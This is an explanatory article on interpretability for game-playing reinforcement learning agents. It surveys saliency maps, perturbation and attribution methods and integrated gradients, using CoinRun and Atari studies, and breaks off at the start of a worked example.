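# Using attribution and dimensionality reduction to find which game objects drive a reinforcement learning agent's decisions

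## Game-playing agents, their networks and the question asked of them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It takes actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually favours the actions that earn more. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the first deep neural network to learn game control directly from pixels, and many agents since then have learned the same way. Such an agent receives only a grid of colour values and a reward, with no labels for coins or enemies. If it plays well, its network has presumably learned to treat some patches of pixels as coins and others as enemies, or has found a shortcut that works just as well in the levels it has played.

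Two techniques help identify which game objects drive an agent's decisions. Attribution divides a network's output among the input pixels or hidden activations that produced it. Dimensionality reduction summarizes a large set of values inside the network as a few combinations of them. Together, they can reduce tens of thousands of these values to a short list of candidate objects, with an estimate of how much each one mattered on a given frame.

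### From a frame to an action

At each timestep the agent receives an observation, either an image or a short stack of images. The first layers of its network are usually convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over the image. At every position, each filter multiplies the values under it by learned weights and adds them up to give one number, an activation. Most networks then set negative activations to zero (ReLU). The grid of activations from one filter is a channel. Because the filter has the same weights everywhere, a pattern produces much the same response wherever it appears. Filters in the next layer take all the previous layer's channels as input, so they can respond to combinations of patterns. Successive layers can therefore respond to edges, then corners, then perhaps the outline of a saw. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan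 and colleagues (2018) pictured such a layer as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the channel.

After the convolutional layers come dense layers, in which every unit reads every activation of the layer before, and then the outputs. An actor-critic agent has two kinds. The policy consists of one score per action, a logit $z_a$, and a formula that turns the scores into probabilities:

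$$\pi(a \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

for an observation $x$. The program draws the next action at random from these probabilities, so the same frame can lead to different moves. The value function $V(x)$ is a single number, an estimate of the future reward $r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, where the discount rate $\gamma$ lies a little below 1 and makes a distant reward count for less than a near one.

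Both outputs come from the same training loop. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced the method, PPO, that researchers commonly use for such agents. The current policy (the actor) plays for a fixed number of steps. For each action the algorithm estimates an advantage $\hat{A}_t$, which measures how much better things went than the value function (the critic) had predicted. It then adjusts the weights to maximise the average, over all the actions played, of

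$$\begin{cases} \hat{A}_t \cdot \min(\rho_t,\ 1+\epsilon) & \text{if } \hat{A}_t \ge 0 \\ \hat{A}_t \cdot \max(\rho_t,\ 1-\epsilon) & \text{if } \hat{A}_t < 0 \end{cases}$$

where $\rho_t$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and $\epsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. Good actions become more probable, but once the ratio has left the band in the profitable direction, pushing it further earns nothing. This device, called clipping, discourages large updates without forbidding them: according to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), clipping limits the incentive and leaves the ratio itself free to move. Two further terms reduce the critic's squared error and reward some randomness in the policy, so that the agent keeps exploring.

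After training, the agent uses only the policy to choose actions, not the value function. Findings about the value function are therefore relevant to the agent's actions only indirectly, through whatever layers the two outputs share.

### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a side-scrolling platform game built to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never played. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right. The level between them contains walls, platforms, boxes that the character can walk past or stand on, chasms with lava at the bottom, stationary buzzsaws, and enemies that walk left and right. The level ends when the character dies by touching a hazard, when it collects the coin, or after 1,000 timesteps. The only reward is a fixed one for collecting the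 coin.

A random seed determines each level. The generator draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, then uses it to draw the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles occur. The $2^{32}$ possible seeds give a practically endless supply of levels. When Cobbe and colleagues trained one type of network on only 100 levels, it solved 99% of those levels and 67% of new ones. With unlimited levels, it solved 98% of both training and new levels. An agent trained on unlimited levels cannot rely on memorised sequences of moves and has to respond to the layout on the screen. However, the coin always sits at the end of the level.

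A single frame doesn't show whether the character is rising or falling, and the right move can depend on this. Atari agents commonly take the last four frames as input, which, as *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, makes movement available to the network. CoinRun can instead paint the character's velocity into the image as two small squares in the top left corner. One ranges from black (full speed left) to white (full speed right), and the other from black (down) to white (up). Cobbe and colleagues also tried stacked frames and networks with memory, and found that the painted squares led to the fastest learning. Because the squares are part of the image, anyone who searches the network for object detectors will also find responses to them, although they aren't objects in the game.

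The main agent in the later work had nine actions: left, right, down, up, the two upward diagonals, and three that do nothing (two of them left over from an action set shared with other games). After an upward action, the character jumps only when the agent next takes an action that is not upward. Down cancels the jump if it comes straight after up, and it also steps the character off a box. Left and right still have some effect in mid-air.

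This agent played the original CoinRun. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) included a slightly different version as the first game in the Procgen Benchmark, a suite of games with generated levels. Several later studies use that version, so their results apply only approximately to the original.

CoinRun's single reward gives the value function an unusually plain meaning. Count the coin as 1, and let $T$ be the number of timesteps until the agent collects it. Every other term in the discounted sum is zero, so the quantity that the network estimates is

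$$V(x) \approx P(\text{coin} \mid x)\cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T} \mid \text{coin}, x\right]$$

which is the probability of success, marked down for the wait. The agent's discount rate was 0.999. Cobbe and colleagues put the length of a well-played level at 50 to 500 timesteps, so a certain coin is worth about 0.95 at the short end of that range and 0.61 at the long end. A value of 0.95 alone cannot tell a certain coin 50 steps off from a 95% chance of one right now. But the distance to the coin hardly changes between one frame and the next, so a sudden drop in the value mostly reflects a lower estimated chance of getting there alive.

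### The network in the 2020 study

In 2020 five researchers trained a network on CoinRun for about 2 billion timesteps with PPO and then examined it with attribution and dimensionality reduction. Its input is one colour image of 64×64 pixels, and its layers follow one another in a single line:

| Layer | Operation | Channels or units |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 7×7 convolution, then 2×2 pooling | 16 |
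| 2a | 5×5 convolution | 32 |
| 2b | 5×5 convolution, then 2×2 pooling | 32 |
| 3a | 5×5 convolution, then 2×2 pooling | 32 |
| 4a | 5×5 convolution, then 2×2 pooling | 32 |
| dense | every unit reads the whole layer before | 256 |
| dense | as above | 512 |
| output | one value and nine logits | 10 |

Pooling merges each 2×2 block of positions into one. Layer 2b, where the researchers found the clearest responses to objects, comes after one pooling step, so it has at most 32×32 positions. With 32 channels, it has at most 32,768 activations per frame, too many to read one at a time.

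The researchers designed the network to be easier to interpret. They started from IMPALA, an architecture that Cobbe and colleagues had found to generalise better than a simpler one, and removed its residual connections, which let information skip layers. They also used five convolutional layers instead of twelve. They judged that this change made the most difference, because it concentrated the responses to objects in one layer instead of spreading them over several. The resulting agent failed only about one level in 200, although the smaller network seemed to need four times as many parallel games in training to get there. Because the network was simplified first, success in interpreting it is weaker evidence about networks that were not.

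The CoinRun network also has no memory, which simplifies the question further. The agents that *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) examines carry information from earlier frames in 256 recurrent units, so an analysis of the current frame misses whatever those units contribute. In the CoinRun network, all ten outputs depend only on one image, and because no connection skips a layer, that image affects them only through layer 2b.

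### What it means for an object to drive a decision

Suppose a buzzsaw lies just ahead of the character and the agent jumps. The claim that the buzzsaw drove the decision could mean any of three things. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) describes a causal chain in which the game's internal state produces the pixels, the network turns the pixels into logits, the logits determine the action, and a sequence of actions makes up behaviour. Each of the three meanings concerns a different part of that chain.

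One claim is that something inside the network detects buzzsaws. To test this, a researcher can check whether the image patches that activate a channel most strongly show buzzsaws, or train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the activations whether a buzzsaw is present. Both methods draw on many observations, but the evidence is correlational. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a layer can carry information that no later computation uses. For example, a network could detect a background ornament without this affecting the agent's actions.

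Another claim is that the buzzsaw influences an output, meaning that it changes a number the network computes on this particular frame. Attribution can help test this, and so can perturbation, where one blurs the buzzsaw and runs the network again. The claim is incomplete unless it names the output. Greydanus and colleagues made separate maps for the policy and the value estimate of their Atari agents and found that the regions most important to one were, in general, very different from those most important to the other. In CoinRun, a buzzsaw might well lower the value estimate from 0.95 to 0.90 while jumping stays the most probable action. Atrey and colleagues stress that perturbation may also produce a frame that the game could never draw, and the network's response to such a frame may not be meaningful.

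The strongest claim is that the agent would play differently if the buzzsaw were moved or removed. Researchers test this by changing the game itself and letting the agent play on, preferably over many levels. Analysing a single frame is not enough, because small changes in action probabilities add up over dozens of steps and the agent may have other cues that lead it to the same place. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, moved the coin away from the end of CoinRun levels and found that their agents mostly ran past it.

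An agent's later behaviour can also depend on an object that doesn't affect the network's outputs for the current frame. For example, deleting an enemy that is still beyond the right edge of the screen may change what the agent does twenty steps later.

If a researcher edits the network to remove one combination of channels and the agent starts dying on buzzsaws, then the agent's behaviour depends on that combination. The researcher still needs separate evidence to tell whether the combination detects buzzsaws in general or some pattern of pixels that buzzsaws happen to share with other things.

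### How the two techniques came together

Dimensionality reduction was applied to game agents before it was combined with attribution. *Graying the black box* (2016) applied t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data as a map, to the last hidden layer of Atari agents over 120,000 game states. This groups whole situations rather than objects within a frame. Olah and colleagues combined the two techniques in 2018 on GoogLeNet, an image classifier. For attribution, they multiplied each activation by the rate at which the output rises with it. For reduction, they flattened the cube of activations into a table of positions by channels and split it into a handful of groups by non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). They noted that the meaning of the groups depends on what is factorized. Activations show what the network detected, gradients show what would change its output, and attributions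 show what caused the output it gave. Each image needed its own set of groups. The 2020 CoinRun study changed this method in three ways. It used integrated gradients, which measure the output's sensitivity along a path instead of at one point. It factorized attributions to the value function. It also computed the groups once, from a few thousand observations, so that each group could keep the same name and colour throughout a playthrough.

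Researchers still use attribution to study game-playing agents. *ReShap* (2026) applies the attribution method SHAP to agents on two Atari games. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses two others, Grad-CAM and LRP, to compare five agents on the Procgen version of CoinRun. Each of these five agents saw only ten levels, and Cobbe and colleagues had found heavy overfitting even with 100, so the attribution maps may reflect memorised levels more than coins and enemies.

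## Saliency maps on the game frame

A saliency map is a heat map over a game frame, brightest where the frame most affects one of the network's outputs. Methods differ in which output they score, how they alter the frame, and how they turn the resulting change into a number, so two reasonable methods can highlight different objects on the same frame.

Several of the methods were designed for deep Q-networks (DQNs), which have no separate policy. A DQN has one output per action, the action value $Q(x,a)$, which estimates the discounted future reward if the agent takes action $a$ now and then plays as usual. The agent normally takes the action with the highest value.

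### The gradient

The simplest score for a pixel $p$ is the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel's brightness:

$$w_p = \left.\frac{\partial Q(x,a)}{\partial x_p}\right|_{x=x_0}$$

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, derive saliency scores from a linear approximation. Close to the frame $x_0$, the network behaves roughly like $w^{\top}x + b$, so the pixels with the largest weights need to change least to move the output. One backward pass gives the scores for the whole frame.

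However, a derivative describes how the output responds to tiny changes in brightness, while asking what the output would be without the ball involves a large change. Greydanus and colleagues add that changing a frame in the direction of its gradient tends to produce an image unlike any real frame, so the map may reflect patterns that never appear in the game. Gradient maps are also hard to read. Iyer and colleagues show one for a Ms. Pac-Man agent that has just chosen to go right. The map has a vague bright area, and a viewer can't tell which objects in that area mattered.

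### Blurring a patch

Greydanus and colleagues replaced the tiny change with a visible one. For each location $(i,j)$ they computed a frame

$$\Phi(x,i,j) = x \odot (1 - M_{ij}) + A(x) \odot M_{ij}$$

where $A(x)$ is a copy of the frame under a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, $M_{ij}$ is a smooth bump centred on $(i,j)$ with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Near the centre of the bump the new frame is mostly the blurred copy, and about 15 pixels away it is practically the original. They preferred blur to a grey square because a square adds edges and a colour of its own. Blurring the ball in Pong spreads out its pixels, so that its exact position becomes uncertain.

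The network then runs on the altered frame $x'$, and each location gets two scores:

$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \big(z_a(x) - z_a(x')\big)^2 \qquad S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(x) - V(x')\big)^2$$

The first score is for the policy and the second is for the value estimate. Greydanus and colleagues used the logits $z_a$ because they gave sharper maps than probabilities did. They scored every fifth pixel in each direction, so each map of an 80×80 frame required 256 altered copies. Because both scores are squares, they have no sign, and a ball that is bright on the map may have raised or lowered the value estimate.

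The blur leaves the agents' memory of earlier frames intact, so an object may get a low score if the agents can work out its position from those frames. In a preliminary experiment, Greydanus and colleagues shrank the memory values by 1% instead of blurring the image. In Pong and Breakout, this changed the policy most just before the ball reached the paddle. They caution that the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

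### Removing a whole object

Iyer and colleagues score objects instead of patches, with a method that Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018) also describe in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A program slides a small template of each object over the frame and marks the places where it fits. It then paints over one object $o$ with the background colour and records

$$w_o = Q(x,a) - Q(x_{-o},a)$$

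where $x_{-o}$ is the frame without the object. This score has a sign. A positive number means that the object raises the expected reward of action $a$, as a nearby cherry might, and a negative number means that it lowers it, as a ghost might. The cost is also low, since Li and colleagues count only two runs of the network per object. But someone has to supply the templates, so the map can't reveal that the agent relies on something outside the list. A list of coins, enemies and saws in CoinRun would miss the painted velocity squares.

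To see whether people could read the maps, Iyer and colleagues showed 40 participants five-second clips of Ms. Pac-Man and asked whether three object maps came from the same clip. Half of the 20 pairs matched, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Participants averaged 61.0%, improving from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second. The agent in these clips had an easier task than most, because its input included extra layers that marked where each type of object was. The study didn't test whether the maps were correct.

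### Separating the choice of action from the value of the frame

Suppose an agent has three actions with logits 2, 1 and 0, and blurring one patch adds 1 to each. This multiplies every exponential in the policy formula by $e$, which cancels, so the actions keep their probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Yet the blur score for this patch is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+1+1) = 1.5$. Now suppose the logits on another frame are 1.0, 0.9 and 0, and blurring a patch swaps the first two. The most probable action changes, but the score is only $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.01+0.01) = 0.01$. A saliency map would show the first patch, which had no effect on the policy, as 150 times more important than the second.

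Adding the same constant to every logit of an actor-critic agent doesn't change its action probabilities. In a DQN agent, the common level of the action values reflects how good the situation is, but it doesn't affect which action has the highest value. The object score $w_o$ has a similar weakness because it is calculated for one action without comparing it with the others.

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) illustrates the problem with a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it lowers the value of every move, so both earlier scores highlight it. Removing a certain black pawn makes another bishop move more attractive without changing the value of the chosen move. This also changes the policy, so the blur score highlights the pawn.

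Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), has a separate term for each of these errors. The first term, specificity, turns the action values into shares and measures how much the chosen action $\hat a$ loses:

$$P(x,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(x,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(x,a)}} \qquad \Delta p = P(x,\hat a) - P(x',\hat a)$$

A change that moves all the action values equally leaves the shares alone and gives $\Delta p = 0$. The second term, relevance, computes the shares again without $\hat a$ and measures how far the perturbation rearranges the other actions among themselves. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they part. SARFA converts it to $K = 1/(1+D_{KL})$, which falls from 1 towards 0, and combines the two terms by their harmonic mean:

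$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

The harmonic mean is low whenever either term is low. The next table shows both scores for three perturbations of a frame. On the original frame, the agent's outputs are 2, 1 and 0, and it chose the first action.

| Outputs after the change | Blur score | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 (all rise) | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 (chosen action falls) | 0.5 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.39 |
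| 2, 1, 2 (another action rises) | 2.0 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.36 |

The perturbation that affects only the chosen action has the lowest blur score and the highest SARFA score, but its SARFA score is only slightly higher than the third row's. A harmonic mean depends mostly on the smaller of its two terms, here $\Delta p$, so the relevance term makes a large difference only when the relative probabilities of the other actions change greatly. Puri and colleagues write the blur score with probabilities instead of logits. That version also gives 0 in the first row, but it still sums changes over all actions.

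In their main study, Puri and colleagues gave 40 chess players, rated 1600 to 2000, fifteen puzzles each, with or without a map of the pieces behind the computer's move. The players solved 57% of the puzzles without a map, 72% with SARFA maps, 41% with blur-score maps and 25% with object-score maps. Puri and colleagues describe the object maps as marginally better than none, which their own figures contradict. These results suggest that a map that highlights the wrong pieces can be worse than no map. The study measures how well the maps help people find the right move, not how accurately they reflect the program's computation.

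Puri and colleagues name three limits, which also apply to the blur and object scores. Removing things can't show that an absence, such as an empty file on a chessboard, mattered. Some removals produce impossible states, such as a game of Pong without a paddle. Scoring one feature at a time also misses combinations. If either of two enemies would have been enough to make the agent jump, removing each in turn may change nothing.

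### What researchers read from the maps

Greydanus and colleagues made saliency maps by blurring parts of the game frame for agents that played Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout well above human level. They watched three episodes of 2,000 frames and noted what stood out.

The Pong agent beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. While the ball approached, the saliency map was bright on the agent's own paddle and almost nowhere else, not even on the ball. After the shot, it was bright only around the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had overfitted to this opponent and was exploiting a predictable game with a memorised sequence of moves. Watching the play alone had led them to think that the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top.

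In Space Invaders, the policy map highlighted one alien before the agent shot at it, and the value map highlighted the same alien shortly before the hit. Greydanus and colleagues interpreted this as aiming at individual aliens. Watching the play alone would not have ruled out spraying shots into the crowd. Breakout agents often dig a tunnel through one side of the brick wall so that the ball bounces above it and scores quickly. In the value map, the far left of the wall became bright within 20 frames and stayed bright for the next 70. The researchers had expected the tunnelling site to be bright from early in the game, and they interpreted the change as a "tunneling mode" that the agent enters abruptly.

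The researchers also used the maps to diagnose agents that played badly. The maps for several half-trained Ms. Pac-Man agents highlighted the corridors rather than the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the rewards, and they found that being caught by a ghost carried no penalty.

These are all untested interpretations of saliency maps. Nobody in the study gave the Pong agent a less predictable opponent, for example, or moved the targeted alien. The Pong interpretation is especially open to doubt because the agent's memory could have supplied the ball's path even when the ball was blurred in the current frame. Atrey and colleagues later surveyed claims of this kind and tested some by changing the game.

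In one experiment, Greydanus and colleagues knew the cause because they had built it in. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, a row of grey boxes with one box per action, in which the brightest box marked the move an expert agent considered best. They trained one group of agents to predict the expert's policy from these frames. A control group had the same training but with random values in the boxes, so those agents had to use the game itself. After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the groups apart by their play. The saliency maps clearly differed between the groups in all three games.

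They then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Video only | Video with map |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Agent with hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

With the maps, 67.7% of the students also named the hint pixels as the main thing this agent used. Every student saw the plain videos first, so part of the improvement could come from a second viewing, although many cited the highlighted dots as their reason for changing their minds. The experiment is good evidence that a blur map can expose a crude shortcut in a fixed place on the screen, but weaker evidence for finer claims, such as which alien an agent is aiming at.

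### Testing the maps against the network

A saliency map may look sensible but depend little on what the network has learned. For example, a method that only traced outlines would highlight the ball, the paddle and the bricks even if the network were untrained. Adebayo and colleagues devised a check for this with image classifiers. The experimenter replaces the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output, and redraws the map after each layer. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned.

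*Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) ran this check on DQN agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders, with 1,000 frames per game. Besides the blur score and SARFA, it tested three methods from image classification. Occlusion covers a small square with a plain colour and records how far the chosen action's value falls. RISE applies many random masks and averages the results. LIME divides the frame into patches of similar colour, deletes random combinations of them, and fits a linear model to the outputs.

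The blur maps changed comparatively little when the output layer became random. To find out why, Huber and colleagues tried two changes to the method. Covering the circles with black instead of blurring them made almost no difference, but scoring only the chosen action instead of all actions made the maps depend far more on the learned weights. This is probably because a random output layer scrambles which action values change, while a patch that strongly affects the last hidden layer still changes them a lot in total. The original blur score measures that total, so it partly reflects how much a patch affects the hidden layers, regardless of which action the agent would choose. LIME did badly on one of the three similarity measures, which compares the edges in two maps, perhaps because its patches follow the colours of the frame whatever the weights are.

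Passing this check doesn't make a map accurate, so Huber and colleagues added a second test, called insertion. It starts from a fully hidden frame and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, beginning with those the map ranks highest. If the ranking is right, the network's output should recover quickly, which gives a large area under the curve of output against pixels uncovered. They measured the chosen action's value $Q(x,a)$, which mostly reflects how good the situation is, and its advantage, which subtracts the average value over all actions and so reflects the choice of action. The next table gives mean areas when the hidden pixels are black, with randomly generated maps for comparison.

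| Game | Output | Occlusion | Blur | SARFA | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | action value | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| | advantage | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.06 |
| Breakout | action value | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 2.13 |
| | advantage | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite | action value | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| | advantage | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders | action value | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
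| | advantage | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.13 |

Of these three methods, occlusion was best for the action value in every game and SARFA was best for the advantage, though versions of LIME beat them both in Breakout. SARFA's result fits its design, but the comparison favored it over the blur method. SARFA and occlusion covered parts of the frame with black, as the test did, while the blur method blurred them. When Huber and colleagues gave SARFA the same blur, its advantage score in Ms. Pac-Man fell from 1.70 to 0.23.

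The same maps did poorly when the test hid the frames with random noise instead of black. A random map beat all of them for the advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders. Switching occlusion from black to grey raised its score for the action value in Ms. Pac-Man from 0.54 to 2.98 on the noise test, but lowered it to 0.32 on the black test, below a random map. A benchmark score therefore depends heavily on whether the map and the test hide things in the same way. With suitable perturbations, however, occlusion still led for the action value in three games, and SARFA led for the advantage in two and came a close second in a third. Researchers therefore need one map to explain why the agent values a frame and another to explain why it chose an action such as jumping.

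### Training a second network to draw the map

Perturbing one patch at a time gives no guarantee that the highlighted patches would be enough, together, to produce the same action. Zuo, Khan and colleagues, in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, presented at the IJCAI conference in 2025, addressed this with VisionMask, a network that learns to draw the maps. For each frame $x$ and each action $a$ it produces a mask $m_a$ with values between 0 and 1. The mask keeps some pixels and fills in the rest with a reference image $r$, normally the game's background:

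$$x_a = x \odot m_a + r \odot (1 - m_a)$$

The agent, whose weights stay fixed, then processes the masked frame, and VisionMask learns from the agent's output. Training favours masks that meet three conditions. First, the agent should still choose its original action under that action's mask, and be less likely to choose it under the masks for other actions. Second, when the mask is inverted, leaving only the supposedly irrelevant pixels, the action probabilities should be as even as possible. Third, the mask should be small, about a tenth of the frame in the best setting.

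Zuo and colleagues compared VisionMask with five other methods on Super Mario Bros., three Atari games, a driving simulator and the 3D game VizDoom. They measured accuracy as the share of frames on which the agent picks the same action after masking. VisionMask scored between 88% and 99.6%. The blur score and SARFA both reached only 17% in Super Mario, but they reached 93% and 98% in the driving simulator. Explainer, an earlier method that also trains a network to draw masks, was much closer to VisionMask, with 84% to 98%. VisionMask also had the best insertion score in all six environments (68% in Super Mario, against 49% for Explainer) and the best deletion score in all but one.

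The accuracy figures overstate VisionMask's lead over the perturbation methods, because VisionMask trains on almost exactly what they measure, whereas the blur score wasn't designed to work as a mask. A network trained to find pixels that produce an action may also select pixels that produce it on a masked frame, which the game would never draw, but that weren't responsible for it on the real frame. The choice of fill for the masked pixels affects the results here too. In Super Mario, the insertion score fell from 67.5% to 51.7% when black replaced the background.

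Zuo and colleagues also edited some frames by hand. In one frame, Mario moves left and the mask highlights a piranha plant. When they removed the plant, the agent chose to jump right. In Seaquest, removing a highlighted shark stopped the agent from firing. These edits directly test whether the highlighted object drives the agent's decision, at least for one action on one frame. Their user study is much less informative. They showed 63 participants nine frames with VisionMask's maps, and over 89% found the maps helpful for understanding the agent. The participants didn't see maps from other methods or predict any actions, so they might have rated a convincing but wrong map just as helpful.

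### Following the maps through training

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, stopped reading single frames and turned maps into statistics. They mainly used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the output and divides it among the units of the layer before, then divides each of those amounts in the same way, until it reaches the pixels:

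$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$, and $q_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$. In most layers of Beylier and colleagues' game-playing networks, this contribution was the positive part of activation times weight. Because each unit passes on all the relevance it receives, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. They then added up the relevance on each object's pixels and averaged it over 50 labelled frames to get what they call an attention profile. They used the same frames throughout training, so any change in the profile comes from changes in the network's weights.

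They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on four Atari games. Two of the algorithms, PPO and A2C, train an actor and a critic. The other two, DQN and its variant QR-DQN, learn action values and train repeatedly on past experience stored in a replay buffer. In Breakout, relevance moved early in training from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle, before the agents' results improved noticeably. The bricks' share of relevance later rose to about 60% with DQN and QR-DQN but stayed at about 20% with PPO and A2C, although QR-DQN, PPO and A2C all ended with similar scores of around 400.

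If the profiles were right, changing the bricks should hurt DQN and QR-DQN more than PPO and A2C. To test this, Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks. At some points during training, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the PPO and A2C agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. Beylier and colleagues also retrained DQN agents with smaller replay buffers, which lowered the bricks' share and made the agents more robust to the new colours. This is much stronger evidence than a bright patch on a frame, because it includes a prediction, a change to the game and a control.

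A second experiment used a version of Pong with two balls. In one variant only the first ball affected the reward, and in the other the agent also earned points for hitting the second ball. The profiles of 50 agents per variant differed accordingly. In 100 trials where an agent could reach only one ball, agents mostly went for the ball with the larger share of relevance. Agents from the first variant still gave the unrewarded second ball some relevance and sometimes went for it. Swapping the balls' colours did not change this pattern.

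Beylier and colleagues repeated the main analyses with gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the frame) and the blur method. The overall patterns held, including the importance of the bricks to DQN and QR-DQN, but the exact shares of relevance varied. In the two-ball game, these three methods assigned over 60% of the relevance to the background, far more than LRP did. An object's share also depends on its size. Doubling the size of the ball gave it a much larger share even before the agent had learned anything. Comparing the same object between agents, or between stages of training, is therefore safer than concluding that one object matters more than another because its share is larger.

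The profiles also need every object to be labelled in advance, and they leave out relations such as the distance between the ball and the paddle. Like the other maps of the frame, they identify only locations, so a high score on the bricks doesn't show whether the network responds to their colour, their edges or the gaps between them. Attribution to hidden activations is better suited to answering that question.

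## Attributing the value estimate to a hidden layer

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* argues that single pixels are a poor unit of explanation, because a pixel's meaning depends on the pixels around it, and changing the brightness or contrast alters pixels without altering what the picture shows. In a hidden layer, each score belongs to a channel as well as a position, so we can check whether a particular detector's response at a particular place affected the output. Summing the scores over channels gives an ordinary saliency map, which doesn't show which detector mattered at each place. Summing over positions ranks the channels without showing, for example, which of two enemies mattered.

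*Understanding RL Vision*, the 2020 CoinRun study, mainly uses layer 2b. The network's filter and pooling sizes imply that each position in this layer draws on a patch of the frame about 24 pixels wide, so the position of a score shows only roughly where the relevant object is.

To attribute the value estimate to this layer, they split the network in two:

$$V(x) = F(A(x))$$

Here $A$ turns the frame $x$ into the activations of layer 2b, and $F$ turns those activations into the value estimate. The split is exact because no connection skips the layer.

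### From the gradient to integrated gradients

Let $a = A(x)$ be the activations for one frame and $a_i$ one of them. A simple score multiplies the activation by the output's sensitivity to it:

$$a_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(a)$$

This is gradient times activation, the method that *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used. It is exact when $F$ is a weighted sum, because the derivative is then the weight. But the gradient at the final activation can differ from the gradient at smaller activations. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(u) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-u)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $u$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $u = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $u$ gets a score of zero, even though setting $u$ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. A coin detector could get a score of zero for the same reason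 if its activation is past the point where increasing it further changes the value estimate.

Their method, integrated gradients, averages the sensitivity along a path from a starting point, the baseline, to the actual values. In CoinRun the researchers used a straight line from zero:

$$\text{IG}_i = a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha a)\,d\alpha$$

At $\alpha = 0$ every unit's activation is zero, and at $\alpha = 1$ every unit has its actual activation. In the example above, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying this by $u = 2$ attributes the whole change of 1 to $u$.

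The scores also add up to a meaningful total. To see why, follow the output along the line by defining $g(\alpha) = F(\alpha a)$. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i a_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha a)$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0)$, which is $F(a) - F(0)$. Integrating the right side gives the sum of the scores. Since $F(a) = V(x)$,

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = V(x) - F(0)$$

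Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. The proof still holds when ReLU puts kinks in $F$, as long as the line crosses them at isolated points instead of running along one.

In the CoinRun network, any difference between the two methods comes from biases, the constants that layers add to their weighted sums. Without biases, halving every activation in layer 2b would halve the output. The sensitivities would be the same at every point on the line, so both methods would give the same scores. $F(0)$ would also be zero, but the researchers found it to be of the same order of magnitude as the average value estimate, so at least some biases are substantial.

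### A worked example

Suppose that only two units matter, a coin unit $a_1$ and an enemy unit $a_2$, and that

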